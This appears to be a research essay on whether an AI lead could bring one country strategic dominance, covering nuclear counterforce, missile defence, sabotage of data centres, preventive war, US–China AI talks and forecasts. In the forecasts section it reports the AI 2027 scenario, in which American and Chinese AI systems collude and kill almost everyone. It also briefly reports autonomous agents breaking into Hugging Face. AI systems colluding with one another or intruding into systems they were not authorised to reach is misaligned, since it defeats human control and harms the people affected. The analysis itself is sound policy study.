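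Even a tenfold fall in costs is doubtful. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between 28 and 48 per cent of their money on research and development and just over 20 per cent on administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31 to 51 per cent to make their products, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues that manufacturing costs would fall as well, because most of the price of many parts covers engineering and testing. A device that helps a satellite work out which way it is facing can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. This is a fair point about specialised electronics, but it applies less to fuel, metal and launch sites.

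#### Golden Dome

American missile defence is currently far too small to stop a Russian or Chinese attack. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming the enemy used no decoys.

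In 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan to defend the whole country with interceptors on the ground and in space, and put its cost at $175 billion. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion, and other estimates are higher. Space-based interceptors are expensive because they orbit the Earth, so most are out of range of any given launch and many are needed. A study that year by the American Physical Society estimated that countering ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could make 100,000 affordable. At the same ratio, those could counter about 60 missiles, which is far fewer than Russia has but might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike.

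Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a large enough lead in AI. With a lag of four to eight months, China would have equally good engineering tools long before the United States finished building, unless the American lead grew substantially. Pimpale expects it might, as AI speeds up its own development and governments stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories.

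### Why finding every weapon is so hard

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they grant that AI could help find nuclear weapons. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software could search them for missile trucks. But they expect physics and fairly cheap countermeasures to keep an attacker from finding every weapon at once.

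Submarines are the best example of why AI may struggle to defeat nuclear deterrence. Seawater blocks radar, and sound underwater bends, scatters and mixes with the noise of ships and waves. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but an attacker would have to place those sensors across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including waters where the other side could sabotage them. Pimpale agrees that satellites could reveal a submarine only briefly, and that an attacker would need underwater drones to follow it.

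An attacker can gain a temporary advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy eventually built quieter ones. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even so, Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

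A defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to hide its weapons. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks and move the real ones at night or under cloud. It can also add decoys to its missiles, which usually costs less than adding interceptors. If it suspects a rival is watching its missile tests to train software, it can alter the tests to mislead that software. Pimpale argues that the side with better AI would overcome each trick faster than the defender could invent another. That is plausible for tricks that rely on software, but many of these need only cloth, plywood and a driver, so the attacker might have to buy an expensive new sensor to counter a cheap change.

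Whether AI could defeat deterrence depends heavily on whether the defender notices the threat in time to respond. Russia and China would see thousands of new interceptors in orbit years before they were ready, but they would have no such warning of a sudden improvement in how American computers analyse existing images. Winter-Levy accepts that this improvement could create a dangerous period before Russia or China knew they had to respond. This seems the most realistic way for a short AI lead to threaten deterrence. It would mainly endanger missile trucks and other targets on land, because better analysis can't find a submarine that the sensors never detected.

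### What happens if the leaders are cut off

An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by cutting the defender's leaders off from their forces instead of destroying every weapon. The latest AI models have improved fastest at hacking, so a lead of months in AI may matter most for this kind of attack. But the attacker would face old and varied equipment, separate backup networks and command bunkers hundreds of metres underground. Rehearsing on the real networks would also be risky, because the defender could mistake it for the start of a war.

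Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes it as apparently designed to fire the remaining missiles automatically, while Pimpale says it passed the decision to officers in a bunker. In either case, an attacker who killed the Soviet leadership could still have faced retaliation.

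Such defences make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that a country afraid of AI-guided assassination might let more people order a launch, or build a Dead Hand of its own. A false alarm or a rogue officer could then start a war. SIPRI's researchers think armed forces now use AI around nuclear weapons mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Horowitz (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on that list. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that the principle of keeping a human in charge is necessary but not enough, because governments have not agreed what it requires or how to enforce it.

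### How many warheads would survive?

The table shows how much of each arsenal would survive a strike that destroyed 95 or 99 per cent of it, and how many of the surviving weapons would get past a missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of them.

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads before the strike | 4,400 | 620 |
| Left if 95% are destroyed | 220 | 31 |
| Of those, warheads that get past the defence | 22 | 3 |
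| Left if 99% are destroyed | 44 | 6 |
| Of those, warheads that get past the defence | 4 | fewer than 1 |

These figures don't account for which weapons survive. Nearly 1,800 of Russia's warheads are for shorter-range weapons, and 5 per cent of its long-range ones would be about 130. Warheads in storage are also useless without a working missile or aircraft. Most of the surviving warheads would probably be on submarines, and an average Chinese submarine carries 12. Most of China's newer long-range warheads probably have yields of several hundred kilotons, at least ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb, so even the three warheads in the table could kill more than a million people if they hit large cities.

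An attacker's chance of destroying every target falls quickly as the number of targets rises. If a country has 300 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 300 is about 5 per cent (0.99^300). On average, three launchers would survive. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each launcher could be no more than about one in 6,000.

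Missile defence greatly improves these odds. If each launcher has a 1 per cent chance of surviving and the defence stops 90 per cent of the missiles, each launcher has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting a missile through. The chance that no missile gets through rises from 5 to 74 per cent. Pimpale is therefore right to treat missile defence as what makes the rest of the plan viable, but a president would still have about a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

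All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, so destroying one launcher doesn't change the chance that the next will survive. A single failure of command would break that assumption. If a cyberattack had a 20 per cent chance of cutting Chinese leaders off from every launcher until the strike was over, the chance of complete success would rise from 5 to 24 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). In the extreme case, where all 300 attacks succeeded or failed together, it would be 99 per cent.

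Failures that affect the whole strike at once can also hurt the attacker. If there were a 20 per cent chance that the defender got a clear warning and fired first, the chance of success would fall from 5 to 4 per cent, and the attacker would suffer full retaliation if the warning came. A type of decoy that fooled the attacker's software once would probably fool it everywhere. A planner would have to guess how likely such failures were, because nobody can test a disarming strike in advance.

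Strategists disagree about whether being able to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons would be useful. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American governments have long followed a different approach, known as damage limitation, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If so, AI could matter even without making a perfect strike possible, because a president who expected to lose fewer cities might make more credible threats. Saving cities probably is as valuable as damage limitation assumes, but the threats would work only if the rival believed that the president would accept losing two.

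### Why the American monopoly did not bring dominance

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. Soviet spies helped end the monopoly early, but four years is much longer than any recent lead in AI. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June Stalin cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. He supplied the city by air until Stalin gave up the blockade in May 1949. The bomb had not stopped Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting down the transport planes.

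The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender or keep the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

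Winter-Levy gives political reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. They also thought they had more time than they did, since American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

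The monopoly is therefore imperfect evidence about AI, because it shows little about what a government would do if it were confident of winning with few losses. The 1950s are a better test, because by then the United States had many more bombs and the Soviet Union had few ways to hit back. Some American officers favoured a preventive war, but President Eisenhower rejected it in his national security policy.

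In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, nuclear superiority helped the United States bargain for a favourable compromise, but the United States could not dictate terms. It had about 25,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union had a little over 3,000. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles from Cuba. In return, President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

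Pimpale imagines that a modern leading state might gain a decisive strategic advantage without a war. It could display its new satellites and interceptors, and its rival might give in once it saw that resistance was hopeless. But the rival would have to believe that the untested system worked and that the leading state would use it.

### What deterrence permits

Nuclear weapons are best at preventing conquest. A government facing invasion or overthrow has little left to lose, so others believe it might use them. The threat is much less believable when less is at stake. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States.

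Recent wars show how much violence can occur under nuclear deterrence. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged or destroyed several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. That May, India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. India and Pakistan both took care to keep the fighting conventional.

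Goldstein and Salib conclude that a country with far better AI could win proxy wars and take over regions that its rivals cared about but would not risk destruction to defend. If China had such a lead, the United States could probably still protect its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. The same would apply to China or Russia if the United States were ahead. Taiwan is a harder case because Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and might take much greater risks over it than over other disputes.

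Economic pressure has limits too. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet have had little success in making its government do anything it strongly opposes. AI could make the leading country's economy much larger than its rivals' without removing those limits.

However, a nuclear arsenal does not protect a country from falling behind. The Soviet Union still had more than 25,000 warheads when it broke up in December 1991, and no foreign army had invaded. Its economy had been stagnating for years and its republics wanted independence, problems that nuclear threats could not have solved. If Russia or China fell behind in AI, it could likewise lose markets, allies and influence over the rules of world trade, and nuclear retaliation for any one of those losses would be suicidal.

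## How would rivals respond if one power pulled ahead?

A rival that feared losing permanently would probably start with spying and hacking, which could erase a lead of a few months but would be unlikely to hold back a determined leader for years. War could set a leader back further but would cause terrible harm, and there is little public evidence that Beijing or Moscow expects AI to make war necessary. Alliances help the United States gain primacy but also make it harder for any single country to dominate. The agreements that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 deal with accidents and do not limit the capabilities of either country's AI.

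### Sabotaging the leader's data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. They reason that an American project would endanger China because the system might threaten everyone if the Americans lost control of it, and the Americans could dictate to China if they kept control. China would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They argue that both countries, knowing this, would hold back, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

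The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first read the developers' messages. Hendrycks and his co-authors think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would usually be enough for this. Hackers or bribed staff could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the victim might blame bad luck. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations would come next, then missile strikes on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

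A threat to stop a leader's AI project can restrain the leader only if its rivals can see the project, can stop it, and can convince the leader that they would.

Rivals can spot a site with a million chips in satellite photographs, but it is harder to judge what is happening inside. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China, and that predicting a new technology's effects is harder than stealing its plans. Influential figures in China are also more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might misjudge what it sees even if it watches the right laboratory. There is also no obvious moment to act, since the leader could enlarge its training runs a little at a time. But vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which flight into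 NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down, and it would probably send more if it knew that NATO would not shoot any down.

Stopping the project would be harder in practice than in theory. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that no defence can currently protect a surface data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But an attacker would have many targets. Even Colossus 2, the largest American site, has less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the chips Nvidia will ship in 2026. Destroying it would end any training run there, but the owner could start again elsewhere. A finished model would be even harder to destroy because a copy fits on a hard drive.

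Past sabotage has mostly delayed rivals' programmes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger programme in secret.

A big lead in AI would also give the leading country some protection against sabotage. A laboratory whose AI finds flaws that Chinese models miss can repair its own software before Chinese hackers get in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. They expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while but not to halt it permanently.

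The last condition is that Washington must believe the threat. Great powers hack one another routinely, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be a far graver step. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might mistake a real one for a bluff. China could make its threats more believable by starting with small attacks and escalating slowly, but that takes time, and a government that feared an intelligence explosion might think it had very little.

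Delaney puts the chance that all this happens at about 25 per cent. Delaney multiplies a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington backs down instead of risking a world war. These figures are one analyst's guesses. A six-month delay would cancel most or all of the present American lead, but only a small part of a three-year lead. Sabotage therefore works best against short leads, which are the least likely to produce dominance anyway. As Delaney says, Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because it has no other way to compete.

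### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects to become permanently weaker may prefer to fight now rather than submit later. In 1941 the United States, which supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, stopped selling it. Japan had at most two years of reserves, and its leaders attacked that December although several of them doubted they could win a long war. Promises of restraint from the stronger side often can't prevent such a war, because nothing would make that side keep them once it was strong enough to break them.

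A Chinese leader considering such an attack over AI would be much less certain of the danger than Japan's leaders were about oil. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things a rival might doubt: that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese leaders gave each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, they would see a 12.5 per cent chance of a threat to their state's survival.

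If the rival's leaders cared only about survival and were sure that an attack would stop the American project, attacking would make sense only if it carried less than a 12.5 per cent risk of their own destruction. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the limit would fall to about 7 per cent. Bombing the American mainland is surely riskier than that. But leaders who were 80 per cent sure of each point would put the danger at 51 per cent, and might accept a risk nearly that high from attacking. The rival's beliefs therefore matter most, whether or not they are true.

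RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes policy exercises in which American participants imagined China reaching AGI first. Their views on the size of the first-mover advantage shaped how seriously they considered responses that might undermine stability in a crisis. Americans could be as tempted as anyone to strike early if they were falling behind.

Governments have considered preventive attacks before without carrying them out. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This is only partly reassuring, because a Chinese bomb did not threaten to end American independence. Patell and Guest find that scholars disagree widely about the danger of a preventive attack over AI, with Hendrycks and his co-authors rating it among the highest and a group led by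 Zachary Burdette of RAND among the lowest.

Beijing has not behaved like a government that expects to lose everything. It has kept large shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips out of the mainland, and in November Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" on China's wish to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A leadership that thought American superintelligence was two years away would probably take every chip it could get. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Putin now plays down the value of having the latest AI, which may be bravado but does not sound like preparation for a war over AI.

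Some American behaviour could change these views. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, treated it as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore mistake a private company's breakthrough for a government weapon.

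### Allies, bases and the China–Russia partnership

The American lead depends on lithography machines from the Netherlands, processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own limits on exporting chip-making equipment. China has no partners with comparable factories, so it has to learn to make nearly everything itself. The United States has roughly 80,000 troops based in Japan and South Korea, while China has no comparable bases near American territory. The United States and its allies together are also rich enough to meet Davidson's condition for outgrowing everyone else.

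These advantages favour a coalition rather than a single dominant power. The Dutch and South Korean governments could withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips from the United States if it tried to dictate to them. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that countries band together against whichever country looks most threatening, which is not always the strongest. Few countries combined against the United States after 1991, mainly because few feared that it would conquer them. If the United States did seek a decisive strategic advantage, it would threaten its allies too, and they might then band together against it.

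On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi and Putin together in Shenzhen. The trip raised new doubts among American allies about his closeness to both men, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, summed up the meeting as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

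China can also restrict exports of critical metals. It refines nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in military radar, and dominates the processing of rare earths, which are used in motors and missiles. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Reimposing the ban would hurt American weapons makers more than AI laboratories, and allies could in time build their own refineries. The ban would therefore make American dominance harder to achieve but would not prevent it.

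China and Russia together would be a more serious obstacle. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* contrasts the deep partnership between Xi and Putin with Trump's claims of friendship. Their countries' 2001 treaty obliges them to consult each other in a crisis but does not oblige them to fight for each other. Even so, an American president could not safely attack one and ignore the other. Many missiles fired from American silos at China would fly over Russia, and Russian leaders would have minutes to decide whether their country was the target.

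To disarm both China and Russia, the United States would have to destroy 799 land-based launchers, compared with 475 for China alone. If each attack independently had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would fall from about one in 120 to one in 3,000. A partnership between China and Russia would make a disarming strike much harder even if they shared no AI models.

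### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest propose that the United States show in advance that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They call this restraint, and recommend it because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to America even if it won.

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals by binding itself, for example with a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest point out that a state with overwhelming power might not care about embarrassment, since other governments could no longer punish it, and that the gains from breaking its word could far exceed penalties that look large today. They add that the leaders who made the pledge might change their minds or leave office. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make an attack on a rival difficult or impossible whatever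 later leaders wanted. Delaney describes a similar idea, though few governments would give up the control it requires. The government could build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to train a successor without the same rule.

Patell and Guest accept that fully reassuring rivals would be very hard if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain the advantage, but easier if rivals were unsure. In the earlier calculation, if Chinese leaders lowered their estimate of the chance that America would use its advantage against them from 50 to 20 per cent, the danger they saw would fall from 12.5 to 5 per cent. The promise of restraint would also need to last only until China expected to catch up. Restraint would remove a reason for sabotage, making the leader more likely to finish its project, but a leader that had really given up the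 means to coerce others would not dominate them.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should stop treating AGI as a race with one decisive finish, though they do not propose slowing AI development. They want Washington to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the transition to AGI goes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

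This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors want both countries to leave their data centres vulnerable, to agree not to fortify them, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Resilience makes sabotage harder, so if only the leader became resilient, it could press ahead more safely. If its rivals also became resilient, its lead would be worth less, because they could withstand whatever it did with that lead. Countries would probably choose resilience, since few governments would leave their most valuable industry exposed to a rival's hackers.

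### Why slowing down together is difficult

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful approach to AGI and a faster one that neglects safety and produces riskier AGI. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first and receives the larger benefit, but the other also gains something as the technology spreads.

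The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The country that finishes first gains 10 and the other gains 4. If both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of finishing first, while a country that races alone has an 80 per cent chance. If the winner raced, both countries suffer a loss. The figures show one country's average result.

| | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 7 | 7 |
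| It races and the other is careful | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| It is careful and the other races | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Both race | 5 | 4 |

If the loss is 2, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race and end up with 5 instead of 7. If the loss is 3, neither gains by racing when the other is careful, but each would still race if it expected the other to. An agreement could therefore hold only if the countries could check on each other. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

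A short lead should make agreement easier. If the second country arrived soon after the first and gained 8 instead of 4, being careful together would be worth 9 to each, while racing alone would be worth only 8, even with the smaller loss. So the case for an agreement is strongest when neither side expects to win permanently.

Amodei shares this concern about safety but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so he wants to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" (quoted in Qian). With a six-month lead, American companies could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before China caught up. The slowdown could probably last somewhat longer, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models and would slow down too.

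Steps that lengthen the American lead, such as export controls and blocks on distillation, also give China more reason to fear it. Qian doubts that any lead would feel long enough to Americans. American companies could still use a lead of several months to test a dangerous model more carefully without Beijing's consent, but a pause of several years would require it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

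The United States and China have slowly begun to talk about AI. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue, and after a summit in Washington that September they announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. China's foreign ministry scheduled the next round of talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

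On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was under way. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 19 November in Shenzhen, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. He didn't define "major" or how much a person must do, so an army could comply by having an officer approve a list of targets in seconds. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a more general call from Xi for both countries to keep AI under human control.

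A warning through the incident channel could stop Beijing from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology quoted by VOA, expects that the channel would likely be used if an autonomous AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. This has become a realistic worry, since hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

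The agreements do not address America's lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued its rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows. Trump did tell Fox News that America might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That would let China buy American chips, but only ones a few years behind the newest.

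In a joint declaration issued the same day, the three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The declaration did not mention talks on reducing arsenals, which China rejects because its own arsenal is much smaller. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would force nobody to comply.

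## What do forecasters predict, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Most experts expect no single power to dominate by the mid-2030s. When the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 of them in late 2025, 7 per cent thought the United States would be the dominant power in 2036 and 4 per cent thought China would. Writers who expect AI to bring dominance mostly treat 2027 and 2028 as the decisive years and usually think the United States is more likely to win. Earlier forecasters have a poor record on AI leadership. They repeatedly predicted that the gap between the United States and China would close or grow to years, but neither has happened since 2023.

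### Three scenarios built on chips

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected automated researchers to turn it into superintelligence within about a year, and he predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought America could still lose, because China could make up for weaker chips by producing more of them and building power stations faster, and could steal algorithms from poorly secured AI companies. Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund that bets on AI's growth, so he gains if investors expect fast progress, whichever country leads. The dates of his main predictions have not yet arrived, but his fear about Chinese chips looks exaggerated so far, since Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia.

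*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an American company automating AI research during 2027. In one ending, the companies keep racing, and American and Chinese AI systems cooperate with each other and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to make their AI trustworthy, and a world government forms under American control. Among well-known forecasts, this second ending comes closest to a version of Bostrom's singleton with a country in charge.

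Many readers thought the scenario underrated China, and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *Why America Wins*. It expects China to stay three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 per cent. It expects this fivefold advantage to produce only a short lead because American chips are spread among many companies. Google, which had the most compute, had about 15 per cent of the world total, and DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips in one national project from 2026, that project would have 10 per cent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company.

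So far Beijing does not seem to have pooled China's chips. At the end of 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were still competing with one another, and most estimates put China slightly more than three to six months behind the United States. This fits the group's expectation that the American lead would be larger if China did not pool its chips.

The argument about talent is weaker. China trains twice as many science and engineering PhDs as America, but the group says that even a two- to fourfold advantage in researchers would make almost no difference. In its own model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, speed up progress only 25-fold because they have to wait for chips. If a simple power law fits those numbers, a fourfold advantage would nearly double the speed (4^0.47 ≈ 1.9). The true effect is probably smaller, since part of the model's gain comes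 from better researchers. It would still matter in a contest in which the group expects a few months to be decisive.

The forecast also depends on the intelligence explosion coming in 2027 or 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if Washington enforces its controls strictly. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the explosion comes in the 2030s. It believes small differences in enforcement could determine whether the outcome is "total American domination of the future" or total Chinese domination. It would prefer that the two countries stop racing, so it has less reason than most to want an American victory.

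Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 in May 2026. In the first, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington does neither, China stays a few months behind, and it gains the advantage by adopting AI faster and selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic gives no probability for either. It competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and both scenarios support the policies it lobbies for.

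A lead of 12 to 24 months would be hard to reach. In the simple model that gave China a 13-month lag without copying, compute and efficiency together grow 12-fold a year, so America would need 12 times as much compute as China for a 12-month lead and 144 times as much for a 24-month lead. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much, which fits the bottom of its range if China also stops copying. Anthropic expects AI to improve faster by 2028, but in this model faster improvement shortens China's lag in months. A 24-month lead would therefore require American AI to speed up American research in ways that China could not imitate.

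Washington has since adopted part of the programme by restricting access to rented chips, and Anthropic says distillers are getting far less data. If the company is right, the lag should exceed a year by 2028.

### What experts and forecasting sites expect

The Atlantic Council's respondents were much less sure about leadership in particular fields than about dominance. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 per cent expected the United States to lead in technological innovation in 2036 and 44 per cent expected China to. Nearly three-quarters thought the United States would be the strongest military power, while 58 per cent thought China would have the strongest economy. Almost nobody picked Russia in any field, with 1 per cent choosing it for military power and 2 per cent for cultural influence, and 36 per cent thought it might break up.

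The 7 and 4 per cent are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had given American dominance a 30 per cent chance and several great powers a 70 per cent chance, none would have picked American dominance as the most likely outcome. The survey does show that many experts do not connect AGI with dominance. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across any task", and 58 per cent expected it by 2036. About nine in ten expected a world with two or more great powers. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 per cent expected both AGI and no dominant power.

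The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) sampled 231 American citizens, one Chinese citizen and no Russians. Opinion also moves with the news. The share expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50 to 70 per cent in two years, although American intelligence agencies saw no fixed plan to invade. A reader of *Why America Wins* objected that forecasts of an American win based on chips could fail if China attacked, because most of the chips come from Taiwan.

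Two of the council's own economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, dispute the forecast about China's economy. Aylward and colleagues quote them as noting that America's output was $10 trillion larger than China's in 2024 and that, at 2025 growth rates, China would not overtake it until 2041. Before 2020, Bloomberg Economics expected China to pass America in the early 2030s, but in 2023 it moved the date to the mid-2040s.

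Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, asked about AI more directly. The Council on Foreign Relations collected 362 responses from its members and partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents moved a slider between 0, meaning two or three actors could build frontier AI in 2035, and 100, meaning dozens could. Forty-six per cent chose the half nearer two or three actors, and 54 per cent chose the half nearer dozens. Only 10 per cent were near the middle, so the experts were divided into two opposed groups and the average represents very few of them.

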